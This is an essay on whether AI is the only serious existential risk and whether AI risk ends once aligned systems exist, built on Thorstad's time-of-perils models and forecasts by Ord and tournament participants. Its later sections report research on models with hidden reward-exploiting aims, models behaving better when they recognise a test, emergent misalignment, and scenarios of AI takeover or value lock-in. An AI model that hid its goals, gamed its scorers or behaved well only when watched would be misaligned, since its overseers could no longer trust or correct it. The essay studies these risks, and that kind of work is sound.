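Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated the cost of saving a year of life by reducing the risk of human extinction from biological weapons. They supposed that the world spends $250 billion on bringing health systems up to international standards, that this pays for a century of protection, and that it lowers the extinction risk by 1 percent of its level. They also assumed that, without extinction, ten billion people would be alive on Earth at any time for more than a million years, so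 extinction would mean the loss of about 10¹⁶ years of life. They then divided the $250 billion by the expected number of life-years saved to get the cost of each.

The result then depends on the size of the risk, which they estimated in three ways. The first estimate starts from the chance that research on dangerous pathogens sets off a pandemic and assumes that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe. The second extends the statistical pattern of deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks to an attack that kills more than five billion people. The third comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference. Although the estimated risks were tiny, the prices were very low.

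Thorstad adds the other dangers. Let *b* be the biological risk per century and *n* the risk from everything else, so that the total is *r* = *b* + *n*. Ten billion people live 10¹² years per century between them. If the spending cuts biological risk by 1 percent in every century, the expected gain in years of life is:

10¹² × 0.01*b* / [*r*(*r* − 0.01*b*)]

Because *b* is so small, the denominator is almost exactly *r*², and *r* consists almost entirely of risks that the spending doesn't touch. Thorstad also doubts that spending today would lower risk in distant centuries. If the cut applies to this century only, the gain drops to 10¹² × 0.01*b*/*r*. With a total risk of 20 percent per century, the cost of saving a year of life changes as follows:

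| Estimate of biological risk | Millett and Snyder-Beattie | With background risk, cut in every century | With background risk, cut this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| From pathogen research | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| From past wars and attacks | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Biosecurity looks competitive with them or better on most of these figures before the correction, but it is far less cost-effective than they are after it.

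The last column is the fairer comparison. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count the biological catastrophes expected in one century and price one century of protection, so their estimate is for a one-century cut in risk, although Thorstad reads it as a cut in every century. They valued that cut as if no other catastrophe could ever happen.

The correction also gets much smaller when background risk is low. If total risk is 1 percent per century and is reduced only this century, the estimate based on past wars and attacks is $1,800 to $5,000 per year of life.

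When the risk is cut for only one century, Thorstad's expression has the same form as the formula for AI in version C. The gain is the fraction of the risk removed, times that risk, times the value of a century, divided by a total risk that never goes away. (The factor 1 − *n* drops out because Thorstad assumes that a biological and a non-biological catastrophe never occur in the same century.) Someone who values AI safety by multiplying the chance of preventing a catastrophe by the number of people who could ever live makes the same mistake, unless the other risks end.

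If the high risk does end, the correction nearly disappears. If the 20 percent risk lasts only for this century and humanity then gets its million years, the estimate based on past wars and attacks rises from $18–$50 to about $22–$63, which is far too small a change to affect any decision. Thorstad sets the time of perils hypothesis aside for most of the paper, so the large corrections apply to a world in which high risk continues.

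Thorstad concludes from this that if existential risk is here to stay, a higher estimate of it weakens the case for reducing it, because a high background risk makes the future short and a short future is worth less effort to save. Those who want more work on existential risk therefore help their critics by saying that the risk is high, as one would expect them to, and the critics help them by saying that it is low.

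Splitting risk by source shows that this reversal applies only to risks that last. An AI safety advocate who argues that AI is more dangerous than people think strengthens the case for cutting AI risk, provided the danger passes. If the same advocate adds that engineered pandemics, nuclear war and future technologies are also very dangerous, this weakens the case unless the advocate gives a reason why those dangers will end too. This is a reason against the common practice of listing many dangers to show how serious the situation is.

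### Simplifications in the model

All these results treat an existential catastrophe as extinction and count everything after it as zero. That is a natural assumption for a pandemic, but a misaligned AI might leave people alive under permanent domination, or replace them with machines whose lives have some value. The value of preventing such an outcome is the difference between the value of the future people hoped for and that of the future they would get. If the bad future had half the value of the good one and lasted as long, preventing it would be worth about half as much as preventing extinction. If it were full of suffering, preventing it would be worth more than preventing extinction. This adjustment scales the results for one risk and for several alike, so it has little effect on the comparison between them.

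Assuming that every century has the same value is a much bigger simplification. Thorstad tests this assumption by letting the value grow in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, or to its square, while risk stays constant. At a risk of 20 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.5*v* or 4.5*v*, respectively. At 0.2 percent, it is worth 50*v* or 49,950*v*. Growth makes later centuries worth more, so a low risk matters even more. When risk is split by source, growth in proportion to time raises the value of cutting AI risk to about a million *v* in version A, but only to 1.7*v* in version C.

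One commenter on Thorstad's 2022 forum post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, thought that a century could eventually be worth more than a billion times as much as the present one, judging by the energy that a civilisation might use. The commenter expected that value would grow very fast at first and then level off at a physical limit. Thorstad agreed that constant value was unrealistic, but he had not modelled such growth.

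Lowering AI risk could still have astronomical value in version C if every century after the arrival of aligned AI were worth a billion times as much as this one. With a dozen such centuries ahead, a one-tenth cut in AI risk would be worth more than 100 million centuries like the present. But this would be a different argument for astronomical value, because it relies on how good the near future could be and doesn't need risk to fall. Version A would still be worth several hundred times as much as version C.

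The value of each century might also shrink over time. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad cites demographic projections by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates settle below replacement level and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. That is about three centuries' worth of people at ten billion per century. Lowering AI risk by one percentage point would then save about 300 million lives in expectation. This would be an enormous good, but a very low risk after the time of perils would add hardly anything to it, because few people would be left to protect.

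Thorstad's post-peril risk is also constant. The same commenter thought the model's results depended largely on this assumption, since even a constant risk of one in 10,000 per century leaves humanity practically no chance of lasting ten billion years. Thorstad replied that in most models humanity avoids eventual extinction only if risk keeps falling quickly. The exact requirement is a little weaker. The risks of all future centuries must add up to a finite total, as they do, for example, if risk falls with the inverse square of time.

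Sittler gives a reason to expect the other risks to fall somewhat if a few causes are responsible for most of the risk. If humanity survived another thousand centuries, that would be strong evidence that people had dealt with those causes, since otherwise one of them would probably have led to catastrophe. On this view, version C is too pessimistic in holding the other risks at 7.4 percent for ever. The reasoning doesn't work if new technologies keep bringing new dangers, because surviving the old dangers is weak evidence about the new ones.

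The calculation by source also assumes that AI risk and the other risks are independent, which they may not be. A badly governed world might be prone to both, and a misaligned AI might use a pathogen as a weapon. Suppose AI risk is still 10 percent and the other risks 7.4 percent, but the other catastrophes would happen only in worlds where AI was going to destroy humanity anyway. Making AI safe would then save humanity in only about a quarter of those worlds, and the value in version B would drop from 93*v* to 26*v*. If the two kinds of catastrophe never coincided, the value would instead rise to 100*v*.

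So correlation could raise the loss from 7 percent to nearly 75 percent. This is a weakness of version B compared with version A, but a small one next to the factor of 740 between B and C. Correlation can also raise the value of work on AI. If the measures that make AI safer, such as better relations between the great powers, also reduce the risk of war and biological attack, the formula underestimates their value.

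## How many serious risks there are and how to count them

In version A, lowering AI risk is worth 100*v* only if all the other dangers together pose a risk of about one in 10,000 per century. Nobody can measure that total, so the evidence consists of estimates. Estimates for a single danger differ by as much as a factor of a hundred, and the people who make them divide the dangers into different categories.

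### Estimates by source

Ord's figures from 2020 are still the usual reference. He puts the risk from unaligned AI at 10 percent, from engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers at about 3 percent each, and from "other" human-made dangers at 2 percent. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post that reviews the numbers, lists dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments under "other". Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage get 0.1 percent each. The separate figures add up to about 19 percent, a little more than his total of one in six (about 17 percent), as one would expect when the figures are rounded and the dangers overlap.

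Ord says each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If his figure for engineered pandemics were three times too low, the risk from them would equal his central estimate for AI. The forum post describes even this margin as surprisingly narrow for such a subject.

Ord has since reviewed four of the risks without giving new numbers. He thinks climate risk has fallen, because the worst emissions path and the most extreme estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide now look less likely. He thinks nuclear risk has risen because of the war in Ukraine and the decline of arms control. For pandemics and AI he sees changes in both directions, and none of his estimates for the four risks has changed much.

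The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, produced a second set of estimates. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two) and 80 experts. Vox's *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast* counts 32 experts on AI, 12 each on biological and nuclear risks, 9 on climate and 15 on extinction threats in general.

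Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams that wrote up their reasoning. Finally, they read another team's reasoning and could revise their forecasts. The organisers could not reward correct forecasts of extinction after the event, so they paid for persuasive arguments and for accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts.

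The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The median forecasts for AI come from Hadshar's write-up with the Forecasting Research Institute, those for pathogens from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and those for nuclear weapons from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*.

| Source of risk | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts: extinction by 2100 |
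|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 3.3% | not asked | not asked |
| Other human-made dangers | 2% | not asked | not asked |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | not asked | not asked |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All sources | 16.7% | 1% | 6% |

(The experts in each row are those on the risk in question, except in the last row, which covers all of them.)

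Ord's figures don't support the claim that AI is the only serious risk. AI is the largest, but the rest add up to nearly as much. His list gives little support for counting nuclear war and climate change as serious existential risks, since he puts each at a hundredth of the risk from AI. The other large entries are engineered pandemics and two mixed groups, one of which covers unforeseen risks. Someone who starts from Ord's view would have to reject all three to reach the one-risk version.

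The superforecasters come much closer to the one-risk version in relative terms. They think AI is five times as likely to cause extinction as nuclear weapons and 38 times as likely as engineered pathogens. But they put the risk of extinction from AI below 0.4 percent, which is hardly high enough for a time of perils. In the model that splits risk by source, the value of reducing AI risk is proportional to the size of that risk, so replacing Ord's 10 percent with 0.38 percent would cut version A's 100*v* to less than 4*v*.

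The experts see more danger from AI, but they also put the risk from engineered pathogens at 1 percent and the risk from nuclear weapons at about half that. So neither group in the tournament holds the view that the one-risk version depends on, that AI risk is high and every other risk is close to zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This pattern could reflect temperament as much as evidence, but it makes the one-risk view an unusual combination of opinions.

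The two groups disagree most, in relative terms, about engineered pathogens. The experts' estimate is 100 times the superforecasters', compared with about eight times for AI and seven times for nuclear weapons. Engineered pandemics are a second serious risk if the experts are right, but if the superforecasters are right, they are about as unlikely to end humanity as Ord thinks natural pandemics are. The data are poor, because only seven biological experts answered the final survey and, since the organisers feared spreading dangerous ideas, participants never discussed this question during the tournament.

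The superforecasters' medians for the named sources add up to about 0.47 percent, but their median for extinction from any cause is 1 percent. This gap may not be meaningful, because medians needn't add up and the tournament asked about the total separately. If it is meaningful, the superforecasters thought something not on the list was more likely to cause extinction than AI.

### How much weight the tournament can bear

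Extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe. If an AI kept a few million people alive without any say in their future, Ord would count that as an existential catastrophe, but the tournament's extinction forecasts would not include it. The tournament therefore probably understates existential risk from AI more than from pathogens. The ranking also depends on the threshold for deaths. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first, at 4 percent, and AI at about 2 percent. Someone who doubts that civilisation would recover from a nuclear war on that scale has reason to count nuclear weapons as a serious existential risk.

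The AI forecasts are also old. *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, points out that the tournament took place before ChatGPT's release. The superforecasters' median date for an AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, was 2060. They also expected the cost of training the most expensive model to reach $35 million by 2024, a figure that GPT-4 had reportedly exceeded by 2023. Anyone who raises their estimate of AI risk because AI has advanced faster than forecast moves closer to the one-risk version of the argument, as long as faster AI progress doesn't raise the other risks too.

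Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side moved much after four months of argument, even with money offered for persuading others. They suggest that participants may have been looking to confirm what they already thought. Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. One reader of the institute's announcement noticed that in its survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. Forecasters probably suffer less from this effect. But the one-risk version depends on the difference between 1 percent and 0.01 percent, and a much smaller effect could produce that difference.

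### Newer forecasts

More recent figures mostly concern AI alone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses for comparison a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates by well-known individuals that run up to 99.9 percent, and warns that people define doom differently and often give no date. We can't conclude from these estimates that AI is the only serious risk, because the people who gave them weren't asked about other risks.

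According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the mean estimate among users of the forecasting platform Metaculus in March 2026 was a 5 percent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. AI contributed about 3 percentage points and all other risks about 2. AI's share of the total is about the same as in Ord's figures, but the total is less than a third of his.

In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* assessed 17 threats to human health and found that two, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, have "extinction potential" this century. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that the journal's editors called the likelihood of both low. This is close to a two-risk view, but Ord would choose a different second risk. He ranks the risk from nuclear war far below that from engineered pandemics,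 while the commission counts pandemics among its 17 threats but not among the two that could cause extinction.

AI is not the only serious risk in any broad set of estimates. It is the largest in most of them, followed by one or two others that vary from set to set.

### Risk after this century

All these forecasts stop around 2100 or 2120, but the time of perils argument is mainly about the period after that, when even a very small permanent risk can remove most of the value of AI safety.

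The figures most favourable to the one-risk version combine Ord's estimate of AI risk with the superforecasters' estimates of all other risks. The superforecasters' medians for nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural causes add up to about 0.09 percent over the 78 years to 2100, or a little under 0.12 percent per century. If that level lasted, humanity could expect to survive for less than 90,000 years once AI was safe, and cutting AI risk by a tenth would be worth about 9*v* instead of 100*v*. Adding the half a percent of their total risk that no listed cause accounts for would reduce this to little more than 1*v*. Someone who correctly believes that AI is the only serious risk *this century* could therefore still overestimate the value of reducing it.

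A threat may also become serious later. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn*, reports that the *Lancet* commission treats climate breakdown as an extinction risk for later centuries. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, predicts that further breakthroughs will make even more devastating weapons possible. Forecasts for 2100 barely cover such weapons, and ruling those weapons out matters most for version A.

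A survey after the tournament covered a longer period for AI and asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour. On that assumption, Hadshar reports, the AI experts' median for extinction was 6 percent by 2100 and 7 percent by 2200. The superforecasters' medians were 1 percent and 3 percent. The experts seem to expect a single dangerous transition, with little risk afterwards. The superforecasters put most of the danger after 2100, which might mean that they expect AI risk to last, or only that they expect really dangerous AI to arrive late.

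### How grouping changes the count

RAND's report for the US government (2024) covers six catastrophic threats: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The *Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026* covers five. It includes AI only as used in military decision-making, according to the Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025). The lists differ partly because their authors disagree about the dangers and partly because they categorize them differently.

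The *Lancet* commission even lists one event under two headings. Its account of malicious AI includes autonomous nuclear weapons, and its account of nuclear war includes AI launching nuclear weapons. It also lists loss of control, in which an AI pursues its own aims, under "malicious use", although this doesn't require a malicious person.

Ord's 10 percent estimate has the same problem. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* says it is unclear whether the figure covers only AI that works against its operators, or also AI that faithfully serves a malicious operator or upsets the nuclear balance merely by doing its job. A dictatorship kept in place by AI might count as Ord's "unaligned AI" or as one of the dystopias among his "other" dangers. Tournament participants named biological and nuclear weapons among the ways an AI might kill everyone. Williams suggests that the biological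 experts may have had a biological attack by AI in mind when they gave their high overall figure, since the questions about particular routes to a pandemic didn't clearly include it.

An example shows when this matters. Suppose there are five mutually exclusive ways a catastrophe could happen this century, and that aligned AI doesn't protect people from any other risk.

| What happens | Risk | Group, by technology | Group, by kind of disaster | Does AI that obeys its overseers prevent it? | Does AI that does what it ought to prevent it? |
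|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI seizes power | 6% | AI | AI takeover | Yes | Yes |
| Someone has an obedient AI design a pandemic | 2% | AI | Pandemic | No | Yes |
| Someone makes a pandemic without AI | 2% | Biotechnology | Pandemic | No | No |
| Great powers fight over who will control AI | 1% | AI | War | No | No |
| A dictator uses obedient AI to rule for ever | 1% | AI | Dictatorship | No | Yes |

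Grouping the risks by technology gives two, AI at 10 percent and biotechnology at 2 percent. Grouping them by kind of disaster gives four, and AI takeover is then only half of the total. The total is 12 percent either way, so a calculation that used only the total would give the same answer.

The grouping starts to matter when someone adds that alignment ends AI risk. On the first grouping this seems to remove 10 of the 12 points. In fact, AI that obeys its overseers removes 6, and AI that does what it ought to removes 9. The same problem arises if there is only one risk. Take away the pandemic made without AI, and AI is the only serious risk in the table, at 10 percent. Obedient AI would still leave 4 points of it in place. Some of that might pass by itself, since a war over who gets control of AI first may only be possible once, but someone could order an obedient AI to design a pathogen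 in any century. (Whether misuse would really persist in this way is part of the question of whether AI risk ends at all.)

For the time of perils argument, it makes most sense to group risks by what would end them. A pandemic designed with AI counts as AI risk if the measures that make AI safe would also prevent it. If they wouldn't, someone who calls AI the only serious risk is counting two risks as one, and needs a separate reason to think the risk of such pandemics will end.

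### AI as a cause of other risks

AI can also make other dangers worse without being the weapon or the attacker. For example, it might help more people work with pathogens, or make it easier to break into the computer systems that hospitals and banks depend on. Such cyberattacks would probably not end humanity by themselves, but they could leave it less able to cope with a war or a pandemic. Rethink Priorities raises the possibility that even aligned AI could increase existential risk by speeding up other dangerous technologies, such as bioengineering.

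How much AI adds to biological risk is partly an empirical question. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested one part of it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The participants got safety training and a four-hour lesson in using chatbots, but no instruction in the laboratory work. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with the filters against dangerous biological requests switched off.

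Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, especially growing cells (69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent), and tended to get further through the procedures. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbots often supplied wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

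This is reassuring about what novices could do with the AI of mid-2025, but it is weak evidence about the existential risk, for which skilled biologists and state laboratories probably matter more than undergraduates. Today's models are also much stronger, and a pathogen that could kill everyone would be far harder to produce than the virus in the trial.

As a rough illustration, if AI multiplied the whole risk from engineered pandemics by 1.4, two-sevenths of the new total would be due to AI, and the rest would exist without it. Even the top of the estimate's range, a factor of 2.6, would raise the superforecasters' 0.01 percent to only 0.026 percent and the biological experts' 1 percent to 2.6 percent. This increase matters less than the hundredfold disagreement about the starting point. Someone who starts from 1 percent has a second serious risk to deal with even if AI adds nothing to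 it.

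## Whether AI risk ends once aligned systems exist

Someone who makes the time of perils argument with AI as the only serious existential risk still has to show that this risk ends. If the danger comes with the first very powerful systems and then passes, humanity only has to survive it once. But the argument fails if every later century brings a new chance of disaster from AI.

### Transition risks and state risks

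Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese 2022) applies the distinction to AI. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, and it adds up for as long as the condition lasts. Examples are asteroid strikes and, while nuclear arsenals exist, nuclear war. A step risk, or transition risk, comes with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI.

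Over long periods the difference is enormous. A transition risk of 10 percent leaves humanity a 90 percent chance of survival, however many centuries follow. A state risk of only 1 percent per century leaves a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred centuries and about one chance in 23,000 of surviving a thousand.

In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall uses the distinction to criticise economists who discount the future at a constant rate to allow for extinction. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, which Rendall finds plausible if depressing, but a 99.3 percent chance of going extinct within 5,000 years, which seems to him far too high. One reason is that economists who use a constant rate treat every danger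 as a state risk. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone, but if humanity survives its arrival, the risk may not persist.

Rendall credits this point to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who compares the two kinds of risk to two ways of falling off a boat. A passenger might slip overboard at any moment, which is a state risk. Someone might also fall while getting up to raise the sail, which is a transition risk because the sail only has to be raised once.

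Suppose raising the sail carries a 50 percent risk of falling in, there is no other danger, and nobody knows in which century of a very long voyage the attempt will come. Cotton-Barratt estimates the timing with Laplace's rule of succession, a simple method for events that have not happened yet, which gives a 1/3 chance that the attempt comes in the next century. After *k* more centuries without an attempt, the chance for the following century is 1/(*k* + 3). The risk of falling in is therefore about 17 percent over the next century and about 0.01 percent for the century that starts a hundred centuries from now, allowing for the chance that the attempt has already happened by then.

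In this example the risk per century falls slowly, and no date marks the end of the perilous period. But the risks of all the centuries add up to 50 percent, because the attempt happens only once. Someone who looked only at the next few centuries could easily mistake this for a danger that never goes away.

One critic of the comparison pointed to nuclear weapons. Their invention was also a transition, but it left a permanent risk that rises and falls with world politics, and the critic saw no reason why later technologies should be different. Cotton-Barratt agreed about nuclear weapons but still thought that most AI risk comes with the transition. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that the sail only illustrates this possibility. To show that it holds for AI, one has to find some difference between AI and nuclear weapons. The usual suggestion is that an AI could protect humanity from other AIs,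 which a bomb cannot do against other bombs.

### The first superhuman system

A commenter on Thorstad's 2022 forum post argued that AI is a one-off danger because a first superhuman AI that spared humanity would have a head start on any later one. On this view, AI brings its own perilous period whether or not other risks exist.

The weak step is the inference that if humanity survives the first system, it will have a defender. The first system might be misaligned but too weak to take over. Rethink Priorities considers the possibility that a power-seeking AI might resemble a powerful state, which has its own interests but does not outcompete everyone else. Alternatively, the developers might notice the misalignment and switch the system off. In both cases humanity would survive without a defender, and the next, more capable system would pose the same danger.

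The first system might also be aligned but not dominant. Several companies and governments could reach the same level within months of each other, and a lead that short may not last. Rendall accepts that some risk might persist unless a benign superintelligence gains a permanent advantage over all its competitors. This is a minor caveat for Rendall, who mainly wants to show that long-term survival is not wildly unlikely, but it matters much more for the one-risk version of the argument, because without that advantage there may be nothing to keep AI risk low.

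McAleese is more confident, arguing that total existential risk would probably stop growing soon after superintelligence arrives, either because the catastrophe had happened or because the AI could prevent all further ones. McAleese reasons that, by definition, an aligned system is not itself a threat and a superintelligent one is powerful enough to eliminate the remaining risks. But McAleese uses Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which only requires an AI to be much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. A system could meet that standard and still lack the hardware, legal authority or head start to stop an equally clever rival.

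Rendall takes another reason for optimism from Talbot Page. Some suspected dangers may not exist, and it is not certain that anyone will ever develop superintelligent AI. Whether it is possible is a fixed fact, so the chance that it is possible does not arise anew each century. In Page's words, "there is only one 'trial.'" Humanity is therefore safe from superintelligence if it is impossible or if people survive the transition to it.

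Aligned systems improve the odds of surviving AI in the long run, but they don't make the risk any less likely to return once someone has built superintelligence. If superintelligence is impossible, the version of the argument that rests on AI alone can't appeal to it as either the greatest threat or the strongest defense.

### What a small recurring risk costs

In version A, cutting AI risk by a tenth is worth 100*v* on the assumption that AI risk disappears after the time of perils, leaving only the 0.01 percent risk per century from everything else. If AI risk returns at 1 percent per century, total risk after the perils is at least 1 percent per century, and the same cut is worth only about 1*v*.

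| AI risk in every later century | Post-peril risk | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 100*v* |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 50*v* |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 9*v* |
| 1% | 1.01% | 1*v* |

Even very successful alignment might therefore not be enough. McAleese suggests that the alignment problem could be called solved once the total risk of the transition falls to about one in a thousand. Running that risk once hardly affects the value of the future, but running it every century eliminates more than nine-tenths of that value.

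The critic of the sail comparison asked why society shouldn't settle at a steady risk of about 1 percent. Cotton-Barratt replied that it might well do so, and agreed with Thorstad that the future would not be very large in that case.

The loss is this severe only if the risk never ends. If AI risk stayed at 1 percent per century for ten more centuries and then ended, the cut would still be worth about 90*v*. A few further dangerous generations of AI would therefore weaken the argument only slightly, as long as the danger eventually ended.

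These figures also assume that work done now lowers only this century's risk. If AI would otherwise carry a 1 percent risk in every later century, permanently halving that later risk would be worth about 87*v*, compared with 1*v* from the cut this century. Someone who expects AI risk to recur should therefore put more weight on methods and institutions that keep later systems safe, and less on getting the first system right. This holds only if present work can have lasting effects, which Thorstad doubts.

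### A later misaligned AI

AI risk could return because someone later builds a misaligned system, because aligned systems change over the generations, or because an obedient AI serves someone with bad aims. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case that people could prevent all of these. They argue that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match humans at a very wide range of tasks, could competently pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps far longer.

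Earlier arguments for this idea were much thinner. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes lock-in as one of the weakest parts of the case that this century could be the most important in history. He calls his own main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says that only some informal notes by Riedel support it, with no in-depth technical report.

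The proposed protection against a later misaligned AI is for an aligned AI, or a coalition of people and AIs, to already control most of the world's computing power, industry and weapons. A new misaligned system would start small, and the defender could look for such projects and stop them early. According to Rethink Priorities, *AGI and Lock-In* suggests that a dominant aligned AI would probably withstand such challenges, but this is still speculative, and nobody knows how capable the defender would have to be.

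A harmful AI may always be easier to build than a safe one. According to McAleese, the builders of a safe superintelligence have to make it superintelligent and also align it, while the builders of a harmful one only have to do the first. McAleese compares this with nuclear fusion, since people built a hydrogen bomb in the 1950s but still have no fusion power stations. Once aligned systems exist, though, others can copy the methods that produced them, so people should build misaligned AI by accident less often. There would still be a risk from people who build it on purpose or neglect the precautions.

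The number of people who could do so might also grow. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, partly because governments tightly control the materials and knowledge. Rethink Priorities thinks that similar restrictions on AI are possible but that the falling cost of computing may make them ineffective. If a project that now needs a huge data centre needed only one room a century later, the coalition would have to watch far more people to get the same protection.

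Space settlement would make this harder still. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so a defender on Earth would hear about a dangerous project there more than four years after it began. Each distant settlement would need its own defender, and all the defenders would have to keep compatible aims over very long periods.

### Drift over generations

Human institutions rarely keep the same aims for even a few centuries, because the people who run them die and their successors have different views. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could avoid this problem, since digital systems can store complex values exactly and copy them without loss.

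The basic technique is error correction. In the simplest case, an institution keeps three copies of a file and compares them regularly. If one copy differs from the other two at some position, the institution corrects it to match them. If each copy has a one in a million chance of an error at a given position between checks, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two copies have an error there is about three in a trillion. More copies reduce it further, and keeping them far apart protects them from local disasters. The authors conclude that this could make institutions so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would interrupt them.

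This works best if an AI's goals are in a separate file, so that the AI can learn new things without changing its goals. Current language models have no such file. Whatever goals a model has depend on the same billions of numbers that hold its knowledge and skills, and further training can change both. An institution could still store a copy of the entire system and go back to it whenever the running system seemed to have drifted, but it would lose whatever the system had learned since the copy was made.

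Error correction would also preserve any subtle flaw in the first system's values, so every copy would have it. Majority voting only helps against independent errors, and an argument or cyberattack that corrupts one copy is likely to corrupt the others because they are identical. Intelligent action, such as an attack by a misaligned rival or a human enemy, could therefore get past all the safeguards against random error.

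Rethink Priorities describes value drift as a divergence between an AI's objectives and those of humanity at the time, which raises a further difficulty. Human values have changed a great deal over the past few centuries. If they keep changing, an AI that perfectly preserved its original values would still drift away from humanity's. To stay aligned in this sense, it would have to follow real changes of mind and ignore those caused by manipulation, and it cannot use error correction to tell them apart.

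People or the AI itself will probably also want to replace the system with a better one eventually, and someone will have to verify that the successor has the right aims. If this happens once every ten years, keeping the risk from replacements at 0.01 percent per century means that each replacement can have no more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of going fatally wrong.

Experiments in 2025 fell far short of that standard. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting errors in the systems that score a model's answers. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its aim. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

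Training can make a model behave better, but some of the improvement measured in tests might disappear outside them. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to deceive people or secretly break rules. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of such behaviour fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and they found that this recognition itself made it behave better.

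Training that seems to have little to do with alignment can also undo it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers, some recommending that AI enslave humanity, to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

These results all concern language models from 2025, so they are weak evidence about the long run. A civilisation with aligned superhuman AI would use that AI to check its successors, and might design systems that are much easier to inspect. The experiments do show that a little ordinary training can cause drift, even without an adversary or a hardware failure. They also show that the success of a check can depend heavily on access to a model's inner workings, which a cautious institution could insist on.

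### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

An AI that reliably does what its overseers intend is only as safe as its overseers. Rethink Priorities considers several kinds of bad actor. Some would use AI to take a larger share of the world's wealth without adding to it, while terrorists would use it to kill. Others might not seem bad, such as people in control who had no wish to settle space. Under them, humanity might never get the vast future described in the argument, and on some views that would itself be an existential catastrophe.

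Whether misuse is a transition risk depends on who does it. The risk that a dictator uses obedient AI to rule forever is mostly a transition risk, because he would have to seize power only once, and the opportunity might never return if a decent coalition took power first and kept it. But terrorists could use obedient AI to design a pathogen in any century. If the 2 percent risk from such pandemics in the illustrative breakdown by cause recurred in every later century, cutting AI risk by a tenth would be worth at most half a century, even if no AI ever sought power for itself.

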